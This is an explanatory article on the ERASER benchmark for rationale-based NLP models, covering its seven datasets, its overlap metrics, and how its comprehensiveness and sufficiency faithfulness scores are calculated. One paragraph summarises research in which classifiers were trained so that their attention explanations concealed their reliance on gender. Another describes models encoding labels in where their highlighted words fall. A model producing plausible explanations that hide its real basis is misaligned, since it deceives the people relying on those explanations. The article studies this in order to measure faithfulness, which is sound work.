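# The ERASER Benchmark and Its Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency Metrics

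## What is a rationale, and when is it faithful?

ERASER, short for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning, is a public benchmark for language-processing models that point to the words behind their answers. In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues combined seven English datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. They also proposed two metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to measure whether the words a model points to influenced its prediction. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, still uses both.

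A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews. It splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for each class. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a real film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". The paper's classifier gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and so 0.99 of being negative.

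A rationale is a subset of the input offered as the support for a prediction, such as the phrase "waste of time" in a movie review. A feature attribution instead gives every token a score for how much it mattered, perhaps a high one for "waste" and almost nothing for "movie". Keeping only a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens turns an attribution into a rationale.

### Where the scores come from

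Many classifiers contain an attention layer, which assigns the tokens non-negative weights that sum to 1, multiplies each token's internal representation by its weight, and adds up the results (Serrano and Smith, 2019, *Is Attention Interpretable?*). The weight at a position is a poor measure of how important the word there is, even though the weights look like importance scores. DeYoung and colleagues suspect this is because each representation usually already contains information from neighbouring tokens when it reaches the attention layer.

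A gradient measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for every token. But this sensitivity is not quite the same as evidence. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) explain that a gradient shows what change would make an image more or less like a car, not what in the image is evidence of a car.

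Integrated gradients is one response to this. The method starts from an empty reference input, moves in small steps to the review, and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each average by the change in the token's numbers, so the scores add up to the total change in output between the empty input and the review.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. For text, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing, collects the classifier's prediction for each, fits a weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as the scores.

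Word omission, also called leave-one-out, is even simpler. It deletes one word, reruns the classifier, records the change in output, and restores the word before moving to the next. It can miss evidence that a text repeats. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", deleting only one of them may change the output very little.

All these methods explain a classifier that has read the whole text, whereas in a select-then-predict model, one part picks a rationale and another predicts from that rationale alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two parts together without human highlights. The training penalised wrong predictions, long selections and selections broken into scattered words, so the model learned to favour short phrases that were enough for the prediction. They tested the rationales on about 1,000 beer reviews in which people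 had labelled what each sentence was about. When the model selected 14% of the words to explain a rating for appearance, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81% for an attention-based model and 38% for an older linear classifier, each selecting 13% of the words.

That is a good result, but it shows only that the selected words came from the sentences a person would look in.

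### Convincing is not the same as faithful

Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that an explanation can seem plausible without being faithful. They took short biographies of surgeons and other physicians and removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, so that words such as "he" and "she" helped to predict the job. Then they trained classifiers with a penalty on attention to those words. The classifiers still used gender, but their attention weights were concentrated on other words. A reader who saw only those highlighted words might well find them a sensible basis for the decision.

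The two properties are usually called plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. Lending raises the same problem. Creditors in the United States must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

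Asking people whether an explanation is good, or whether it helps them, does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, although no highlight had anything to do with how the classifier worked. People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. A test of faithfulness should not depend on the correct answers either, because a wrong prediction needs explaining just as much as a right one.

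ERASER scores plausibility and faithfulness separately. A rationale's overlap with the words people marked counts towards plausibility. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure faithfulness using only the model's output. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the rationale is deleted, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only the rationale is left.

Both scores are matters of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness must be too. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did on some inputs. If one such input is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method fails, and the label doesn't help anyone choose between them. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that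 is enough for the intended use.

This seems right, but they offer no scale or threshold and call on other researchers to develop both. They also point out that deletion tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. They do not endorse that assumption, and language often violates it (in "not good", for example, the two words do not contribute separately). Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general definition also leaves choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original. They prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

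### What ERASER took from earlier work

People were first asked to mark their evidence in order to train better classifiers. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the words in film reviews that would encourage someone to see the film or avoid it. From each review they made several contrast examples, each with one highlighted passage deleted. They required the classifier to be more confident about the original review than about any of its contrast examples, by a set margin. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

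Comprehensiveness adapts this procedure by letting the model choose which passage to delete, and it measures the fall in confidence instead of training for it. Some of the procedure's difficulties remain. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they did not need to mark everything, so the highlights were often incomplete. When they compared two paid students working under the same conditions, one marked an average of 5 passages per review and the other 10. They also warned that deleting a passage can leave an ungrammatical sentence, which might make a more elaborate system behave strangely, and they suggested replacing the passage with a neutral mask. Their own classifier recorded only which words were present, so broken grammar could not affect it, but it can affect neural models that read words in order.

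The names of the two metrics come from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019), which identified a flaw in the select-then-predict design. Because the selector and predictor are trained together, they can learn to use the choice of words as a code for the label. Suppose the selector highlights the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get every answer right from the position of the highlighted word. This rationale is short and sufficient, but it doesn't explain why the review is negative or positive.

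To rule this out, Yu and colleagues set three conditions on a rationale:

- **Sufficiency:** the rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the leftover text leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a fixed amount.
- **Compactness:** the rationale is short and mostly unbroken.

They enforced comprehensiveness by adding a third model, trained to predict the label from the leftover words, and by training the selector to make that model fail. For a negative review of a beer's appearance, a version without the third model selected "looks", a full stop and two instances of "no", while the full version selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

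In the ERASER paper, DeYoung and colleagues treat select-then-predict models as faithful by construction because the predictor sees only the rationale, and they report no faithfulness scores for them. This reasoning holds for the predictor, but in the code-word case the selector has read the whole review and in effect made the decision, and the rationale does not show how. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) say more precisely in *REFER* that such models guarantee sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.

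ERASER adopted the two ideas but not the extra model. It runs the same trained classifier again on the shortened text. This takes much less compute and tests the classifier that needs explaining, though that classifier may never have been trained on texts with words removed.

The last idea ERASER borrowed came from image recognition, where attributions are heatmaps over pixels. Samek and colleagues divided each picture into small squares, ranked the squares by their heatmap scores, and replaced them one at a time with random pixels, starting from the top of the ranking. A good ranking should make the classifier's score drop early. They averaged the drop over the first 100 squares, about 16% of the picture, and called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. They also replaced the squares in random order for comparison, and on one of their three image collections, gradient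 heatmaps did worse than random order. ERASER uses the same kind of average for token scores, and the same random baseline.

### The quarrel over attention

By 2019 researchers were regularly presenting attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace tested this practice on the film review above. The trained classifier put its heaviest weight on "waste", but they found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same output of 0.01 with the rest of the model unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across their datasets, attention weights agreed only weakly with measures of word importance based on gradients or on omitting words. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

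Serrano and Smith instead zeroed attention weights from the largest downwards until the classifier changed its decision, and compared this with other orders of removal. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in ten of their 16 models that mix each word with its context, ranking by gradient took fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. They called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

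Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. Several explanations can fit one prediction, which they put as "existence does not entail exclusivity". They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, text by text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. In one of their own tests, they transferred a trained model's attention weights to a simpler model that read each word in isolation. The simpler model performed better with these weights than with weights it learned itself. Some of the original datasets were also poor tests of whether attention explains predictions. On one collection of news articles, a classifier forced to weight every word equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with trained attention.

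The objection about hand-altered weights is strong, but it does not answer Serrano and Smith's evidence against treating attention as a ranking of importance. The larger problem was that each group used its own measure, so their results could not be compared. DeYoung and colleagues, including Jain and Wallace, said they built ERASER because work on explainable language models used different datasets and measures, so nobody could track progress.

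On the benchmark's film reviews, attention matched the human highlights better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129. These results fit the view that attention is often plausible without being especially faithful. LIME's lead calls for some caution, however, because both LIME's scores and comprehensiveness are calculated by deleting words.

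## What does ERASER contain, and how does it compare models with people?

A plausibility score, such as the 0.417 for attention on film reviews, depends on which words people marked and what counts as a match. DeYoung and colleagues took the benchmark's seven datasets from earlier work and converted them to one format, where each example has an input, a label and a rationale. Every task is classification, but the texts range from a pair of short sentences to a full medical article.

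| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average tokens | Share marked as rationale | All evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say whether a clinical trial found that a treatment significantly raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 9,889 | 4,761 | 1.3% | For some validation and test articles |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,671 | 3,583 | 6.6% | For 199 test documents |
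| Movie Reviews | Label a film review positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% | For all test reviews |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 327 | 20.0% | More or less |
| MultiRC | Judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right | 32,091 | 303 | 17.4% | More or less |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a commonsense question | 10,917 | 28 | 26.6% | More or less |
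| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 568,939 | 16 | 27.3% | More or less |

The shares come from the training data. For e-SNLI, there are 549,309 training pairs. The ERASER paper's overview lists 911,938 training items, counting the two sentences of a pair as separate documents.

Some of ERASER's datasets differ from the originals. The creators of BoolQ had not kept the Wikipedia articles behind their questions, so DeYoung and colleagues searched an archive from December 2018 for the closest passages and dropped questions without a good match. A model must now find the relevant passage in a long article. They also removed FEVER claims that the evidence neither supported nor refuted, and claims whose support came from more than one document.

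### Enough evidence or all of it

A rationale can contain enough evidence to support an answer and still leave out other evidence. For example, a trial report may give its main result in both the abstract and the results section, and an annotator who has marked one sentence has no need to look for the other. A model that selects the unmarked sentence then loses points, even though that sentence is equally good evidence.

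DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive annotations for parts of three datasets, with people marking all the supporting evidence. For film reviews, they hired two fluent English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, to read each of the 200 test reviews. They paid $8.50 an hour, and a review took about five minutes. For Evidence Inference, they hired four medical professionals to annotate 125 articles, with only one professional reading each. An article took 31 minutes and cost $13 on average.

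The BoolQ annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three workers read each of 199 documents, and each worker was paid $1.50 per document. The task took 21 minutes on average, so the pay was about $4.30 an hour, which the paper says was less than intended.

The original highlights had clearly missed a lot of evidence. With exhaustive marking, the marked share of the validation data rose from 7.45% to 19.10% for film reviews and from 1.38% to 4.47% for trial reports. Part of the rise for film reviews reflects a different style of marking, since the new annotators highlighted longer passages (12.8 tokens on average, against 6.6). But they also marked more passages, about 12 per review instead of 8. The trial reports had about five marked passages per question instead of one or two, and these were slightly shorter than before.

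Exhaustive annotation matters most for recall, the share of the human-marked evidence that a model finds. DeYoung and colleagues say that recall directly measures how complete a model's rationale is when the annotation is exhaustive, but is only a noisy measure otherwise.

### How well people agree with each other

When two annotators mark different words, no model can match both. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was highest on FEVER (0.854), followed by e-SNLI (0.743), MultiRC (0.728), Movie Reviews (0.712), CoS-E (0.619) and BoolQ (0.618). They describe these scores as substantial agreement or better. Evidence Inference has no score because only one person annotated each article exhaustively.

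These averages are less reliable than they look. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, each annotator is compared with a majority vote that includes their own, which raises the agreement. Even so, only about 69% of the words an individual annotator marked in a film review were also in the majority rationale. A model could therefore lose points for choosing a phrase that a careful reader also chose.

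The instructions to annotators also affect the highlights. In e-SNLI, when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second. A classifier that reached the same answer by comparing both sentences would score lower on plausibility if its rationale included words from both.

### Three ways to score a match

ERASER has three plausibility metrics. Two of them compare selected words with marked words, and the third works on a ranking.

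Suppose a review reads "A dull plot, and the acting is truly awful", which is ten tokens counting the comma. A person marks "dull plot" and "acting is truly awful", while a model selects "A dull" and "is truly awful".

ERASER accepts partial overlap, because requiring an exact match would give the model no credit for finding most of the evidence. It measures overlap with intersection over union (IOU), a measure from image recognition. The IOU of two text spans is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of tokens that appear in either. "Is truly awful" shares three tokens with the person's longer phrase, and the two together cover four, so the IOU is 3/4 = 0.75. "A dull" and "dull plot" share one token out of three, for an IOU of 0.33. A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with any human span is above 0.5, so the model has one match and one miss.

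The benchmark turns these matches into an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's selections that are right) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Only one of the model's two spans matches one of the person's two spans, so precision, recall and IOU F1 are all 0.5.

Token F1 counts individual tokens rather than spans. The model selected five tokens, the person marked six, and four are in both sets. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and token F1 is 0.73. The same rationale scores much higher on this metric because the matching tokens in a phrase still count when the phrase narrowly misses the 0.5 threshold.

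To use either metric on a feature attribution, a researcher must first decide how many top tokens to keep. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids that choice. Suppose a person marks "great songs" in the five-word text "dull plot but great songs", and a model ranks the words as "great", "plot", "songs", "dull", "but". Lowering the threshold adds one word at a time:

| Words kept | Precision | Recall |
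|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| great, plot | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| great, plot, songs | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| great, plot, songs, dull | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| all five | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Plotting precision against recall and joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUPRC) of 0.79. A ranking that put both marked words first would score 1. The score for a random ranking depends on how much of the text people marked. In the ERASER results, it was 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E, so an AUPRC of 0.5 would be excellent on Evidence Inference but worse than chance on CoS-E.

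All three metrics compare positions in a text, regardless of meaning. If a reviewer makes the same complaint twice and the annotator marked only one instance, a model that selects the other gets no credit for it. *Disagreeing Rationales* lists this among the weaknesses of IOU F1 and token F1, along with their use of fixed thresholds and the fact that they don't account for some marked words mattering more than others.

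### How well did models match people?

DeYoung and colleagues used these metrics to compare several select-then-predict models. One was their own version of Lei and colleagues' model, in which the selector and predictor are trained together. They trained it both with and without human rationales. They also tested pipelines, in which one model learns to pick out the evidence and a separate model then learns to answer from it. The stronger pipeline, BERT-to-BERT, does both steps with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

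In the table below, "answers" is F1 averaged over the classes, except for CoS-E, where it is accuracy. "Overlap" is IOU F1.

| Dataset | BERT-to-BERT: answers | BERT-to-BERT: overlap | Joint model with human rationales: answers | Joint model with human rationales: overlap | Joint model without them: answers | Joint model without them: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.708 | 0.455 | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.000 |
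| BoolQ | 0.544 | 0.052 | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.380 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.920 | 0.012 |
| FEVER | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.718 | 0.000 |
| MultiRC | 0.633 | 0.416 | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.648 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E | 0.344 | 0.389 | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.476 | 0.000 |
| e-SNLI | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.903 | 0.261 |

BERT-to-BERT reached an overlap of 0.835 on FEVER but only 0.052 on BoolQ. Differences in the length of the texts and the evidence probably explain much of this gap, because the pipeline selects whole sentences on most of the datasets. A FEVER text has about 12 sentences, and a typical piece of evidence is 31 tokens, or roughly one sentence. A BoolQ article has about 175 sentences, and the marked passage averages 110 tokens, so even a correct sentence would cover only about a fifth of the passage and miss the 0.5 threshold. Token F1, which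 has no such threshold, was also low on BoolQ, at 0.134, so the pipeline was probably also selecting sentences from the wrong part of the article.

In film reviews, by contrast, people marked phrases of about eight tokens, so a model that can select only whole sentences will nearly always select too much. The joint model can select any words, and its selections overlapped more with the human ones on these reviews. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that no single model adapted well to all the text lengths and rationale sizes in the benchmark.

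When trained without human rationales, the joint model had zero overlap with them on five of the seven datasets. Its token F1 was also zero on those five, so the mismatch was more than a slight difference in the phrases chosen. The ERASER paper attributes the collapse on MultiRC and CoS-E to the training method. Ordinary gradient training cannot pass through the yes-or-no step of selecting a word, so the model tries random selections and learns from how well each one works, which is an unstable process. Adding human rationales to the training restored some overlap on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, but not on BoolQ or Evidence Inference.

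The collapse hardly affected the answers. On FEVER, the joint model scored 0.719 with human rationales and 0.718 without them, although the overlap fell from 0.218 to zero. DeYoung and colleagues observe that agreement with people did not seem strongly related to predictive performance. This may be because the model could answer many examples from the claim or question alone, which it received along with the document.

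The two overlap metrics can also rank models differently. On film reviews, training with human rationales raised the joint model's IOU F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285. The comparison between joint models and pipelines is not quite fair, because the joint model was too computationally demanding to run with BERT on BoolQ, Evidence Inference and FEVER. It used an older set of word representations on those datasets, while the pipeline kept BERT.

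None of these models has a faithfulness score, because the authors regard the models' rationales as faithful by construction. They also have no obvious way to compute one, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency both start from the model's confidence on the full text, which the predictor never reads. The authors note in a footnote that their argument for faithfulness assumes the selector and predictor are independent. This assumption fits the pipelines, whose selector and predictor are trained separately, better than the joint model.

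### A results board with public answers

DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER's test answers, partly because they did not think the right metrics had been settled and anyone trying a new metric needs the test rationales. Many benchmarks keep their test answers secret so that nobody can tune a model to them. Developers can tune models to ERASER's test data, and the team planned to collect some hidden annotations later. BoolQ and MultiRC already had secret test sets in other benchmarks, so the team made new public test sets from the original validation data and kept the existing answers secret.

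For a similar reason, they preferred to call their leaderboard a "results board". A leaderboard needs one number to rank by, and they did not want to favour any metric over the others. This was sensible because, in their results, the model with the best answers on a dataset often did not have the best overlap.

### Later datasets and tools

The most prominent dataset to follow ERASER's approach is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For posts that the majority judged hateful or offensive, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 of the 23 tokens in an average post, so *HateXplain* takes each model's top five tokens as its rationale and computes all five ERASER metrics.

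The paper's most accurate model was a version of BERT with attention trained to match the human highlights. Its accuracy was 69.8%, but its attention's overlap with the highlights was only 0.120. A smaller recurrent network (a model that processes text word by word) with the same kind of training had an accuracy of 62.9% and an overlap of 0.222. Training on the highlights raised the smaller network's token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506 but lowered BERT's from 0.497 to 0.411. It is odd that training BERT's attention to match the highlights made the match worse, and the paper does not explain it.

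Hate speech also challenges the idea that a text has one correct rationale. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an agreement of 0.49 on the HateXplain highlights, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and argues that a majority vote hides reasonable differences between readers. It also tests HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, where two experts reached an agreement of 0.62. One of its methods trains attention on graded highlights, which give a word more weight when more annotators marked it. Compared with training on the majority's highlights, this raised AUPRC from 0.753 to 0.798 on the English HateXplain posts, but on the Portuguese comments it lowered AUPRC from 0.831 to 0.814 and IOU F1 from 0.716 to 0.429. Graded highlights may help mainly where annotators disagree a lot, though a single training run on each of two datasets can't establish that.

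Researchers also combine ERASER's datasets with newer ones. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses e-SNLI with HateXplain and Yelp-Hat, a set of highlighted restaurant reviews.

Among software tools, *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) draws the most on ERASER. This Python library runs several attribution methods on a text classifier and scores the results. Five of its six metrics come from ERASER, and it can load both Movie Reviews and HateXplain. ERASER's own code includes metrics and data but no ready-made collection of attribution methods, and it does not work directly with Hugging Face's widely used model library.

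The IOU metric in ferret differs slightly from ERASER's. The source code quotes ERASER's definition but applies it to all the selected tokens at once and returns the plain ratio, with no 0.5 threshold and no F1. For the review of the dull plot and awful acting, it would give 4/7, or 0.57, where ERASER gives 0.5. The difference could be much larger over a whole dataset, since a model whose spans all have an IOU of 0.4 gets no credit under ERASER's rule. Overlap scores from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both used the same version.

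The data remain easy to obtain, although the hosted copies have changed little. Hugging Face hosts Movie Reviews as *movie_rationales* and MultiRC as *eraser_multi_rc*. The latest recorded change to each only deleted old metadata files. That change was about a year old in December 2024 for Movie Reviews and more than a year old in October 2025 for MultiRC. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, also offers MultiRC, with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes as in the ERASER paper.

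People still install ferret, but its development has slowed. As of November 2025, the last code change listed on ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, was from 29 September 2024. By June 2026, pepy.tech had counted 38,941 downloads of *ferret-xai*, 538 of them in the previous 30 days. These figures include automated installations, so the number of users is probably smaller.

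## How are comprehensiveness and sufficiency calculated?

Both scores start from the classifier's prediction on the full text. DeYoung and colleagues note which class it predicts and with what probability, then run the same classifier again without the rationale (for comprehensiveness) or on the rationale alone (for sufficiency). Each score is the original probability minus the new one:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x ∖ r)ⱼ

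sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

In these formulas, x is the full text, r is the rationale, and x ∖ r is the text without the rationale. The classifier is m, and m(x)ⱼ is the probability it assigns to class j given x. Class j is the class the classifier predicts for the full text.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.80 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.25 without the rationale and to 0.70 with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The high comprehensiveness score suggests that the prediction depended on the rationale, and the low sufficiency score suggests that the rationale is nearly enough to produce it. The name "sufficiency" is a little confusing, because a more sufficient rationale has a lower score.

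Class j stays the same in every run, even when the prediction changes. In this example, the classifier predicts that the shortened review is negative, with a probability of 0.75. Comparing the probability of the predicted class before and after the deletion would show a fall of only 0.05, although the prediction reversed. Neither formula uses the correct label, so both also work for wrong predictions.

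Either score can be negative. If comprehensiveness is negative, the classifier was more confident in its prediction without the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if the rationale was really the reason for the prediction. If sufficiency is negative, the classifier was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. This can be reasonable, since a favourable review may contain a few complaints, and a rationale that leaves them out will look more positive than the whole review.

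It is less clear whether a negative sufficiency score is better than zero. ERASER's rule that lower is better implies it is. The ferret source code also marks lower scores as better, but lists 0 as the best value and −1 as the minimum.

### From token scores to a rationale

To apply the formulas to token scores, DeYoung and colleagues first propose keeping the same number of top-scoring tokens from every text in a dataset, regardless of text length. That number is the average length of the dataset's human rationales. People marked about 9% of the words in a film review, so the cut-off there would be roughly 72 tokens. On e-SNLI it would be about four.

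Each metric needs only one extra run of the classifier, whereas comparing an attribution with word omission takes one run per token. Counting how many tokens must be removed before the decision changes can take nearly as many runs. But the result depends on a single cut-off, which is based on how much text the annotators tended to highlight, not on the classifier. Setting the cut-off for film reviews from the exhaustive highlights would more than double the number of words deleted and would probably change the scores a lot.

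The second method averages over several cut-offs, following the AOPC that Samek and colleagues used for images. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1% of tokens, then the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the falls in probability. They use percentages because ERASER's texts vary so much in length. Their formula for comprehensiveness is:

AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x ∖ rₖ)ⱼ], summed from k = 0 to |B|

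Here |B| is the number of cut-offs (five), and rₖ is the set of tokens above the k-th cut-off. For sufficiency, m(rₖ)ⱼ replaces m(x ∖ rₖ)ⱼ.

Each deletion includes all the earlier ones, so the tokens in the top 1% count towards all five results. The tokens ranked between 20% and 50% count only towards the last, and the bottom half of the ranking never affects comprehensiveness. The size of the attribution scores does not matter. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call such metrics "value-agnostic", meaning that two attributions with the same ranking get the same result. An attribution that gives "awful" ten times the weight of "dull" therefore scores the same as one that gives it only slightly more. With ERASER's cut-offs, even the exact ranking often makes no difference. In a text of 100 tokens, swapping the tokens ranked 21st and 50th would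 leave both metrics unchanged.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a review has 100 tokens, so 1% of the text is one token. The classifier gives the full text a 0.90 probability of being positive.

| Top-ranked tokens | Probability after deleting them | Fall | Probability after keeping only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
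| 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average of the five | | 0.304 | | 0.130 |

AOPC comprehensiveness is 0.304 and AOPC sufficiency is 0.130. With the same token ranking but a single cut-off of five tokens, the scores would have been 0.15 and 0.20, and the rationale would have looked weak on both metrics. With a cut-off of 20 tokens, they would have been 0.45 and 0.02, and it would have looked excellent.

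The formula actually gives a comprehensiveness of 1.52/6 = 0.253, not 0.304, because its sum starts at k = 0, where nothing has been deleted and the fall is zero, and it therefore divides by six instead of five. The extra term comes from Samek and colleagues' formula, where it had little effect because they averaged over 100 deletions. With only five, it lowers every comprehensiveness score by a sixth.

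The zero term is more awkward for sufficiency, because keeping zero tokens means running the classifier on an empty text. If the classifier gave that text a probability of 0.50, the extra fall would be 0.40 and sufficiency would rise from 0.130 to 0.175. Entering a fall of zero for that step instead would give a sufficiency of 0.108.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) restates both metrics as averages over the five percentages, with no zero term. DeYoung and colleagues say their published scores follow the formula with the extra term. If so, a comprehensiveness of 0.187 in their results would be 0.224 under Chan and colleagues' definition. The zero term shrinks every comprehensiveness score by the same proportion, so it can't change how attribution methods rank, but it does matter when someone compares a new score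 with a published one.

The phrase "area over the perturbation curve" is also slightly loose here. On a graph of probability against the share of tokens deleted, the stretch between 20% and 50% would contribute most to the area. In this example, dividing the area above the curve by its width gives an average fall of about 0.42, well above 0.304. ERASER instead weights the five cut-offs equally, which gives the first few tokens much more influence. That seems a reasonable choice for judging a short rationale.

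In short texts, the smallest percentages can also come to less than one token. For a 16-token example from e-SNLI, the five cut-offs are 0.16, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 8 tokens. Rounding up gives 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the same single-token deletion counts twice. Rounding down gives 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8, so the first two sufficiency tests use an empty text. DeYoung and colleagues give no rounding rule in their paper.

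The code in ferret skips any cut-off that selects the same tokens as the one before. Suppose the predicted probability falls by 0.40, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 after deleting 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. Averaging all five values gives 0.52, but ferret skips the repeated 0.40 and averages the other four to get 0.55. If no cut-off selects any tokens, ferret returns 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency, the worst possible sufficiency score.

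### What ERASER found

DeYoung and colleagues used AOPC to compare attention, simple gradients and LIME. They trained one classifier for each dataset and applied all three methods to it, so differences between the methods' scores on the same dataset come only from how they rank the tokens. For comparison, they also averaged the results of ten random token rankings.

These are the comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better:

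| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

And these are the sufficiency scores, where lower is better:

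| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME had the best score on six of the seven datasets on both metrics, and it often beat random rankings by a large margin. On film reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random rankings, and its sufficiency was 0.093, compared with 0.330.

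The random column makes some of the other scores easier to interpret. On CoS-E, attention scores 0.080 for comprehensiveness, only slightly more than the 0.072 from deleting random words. The random baselines also differ greatly between the two metrics. On film reviews, random words score 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, mainly because the comprehensiveness test always leaves the classifier at least half the text, while the sufficiency test leaves it at most half.

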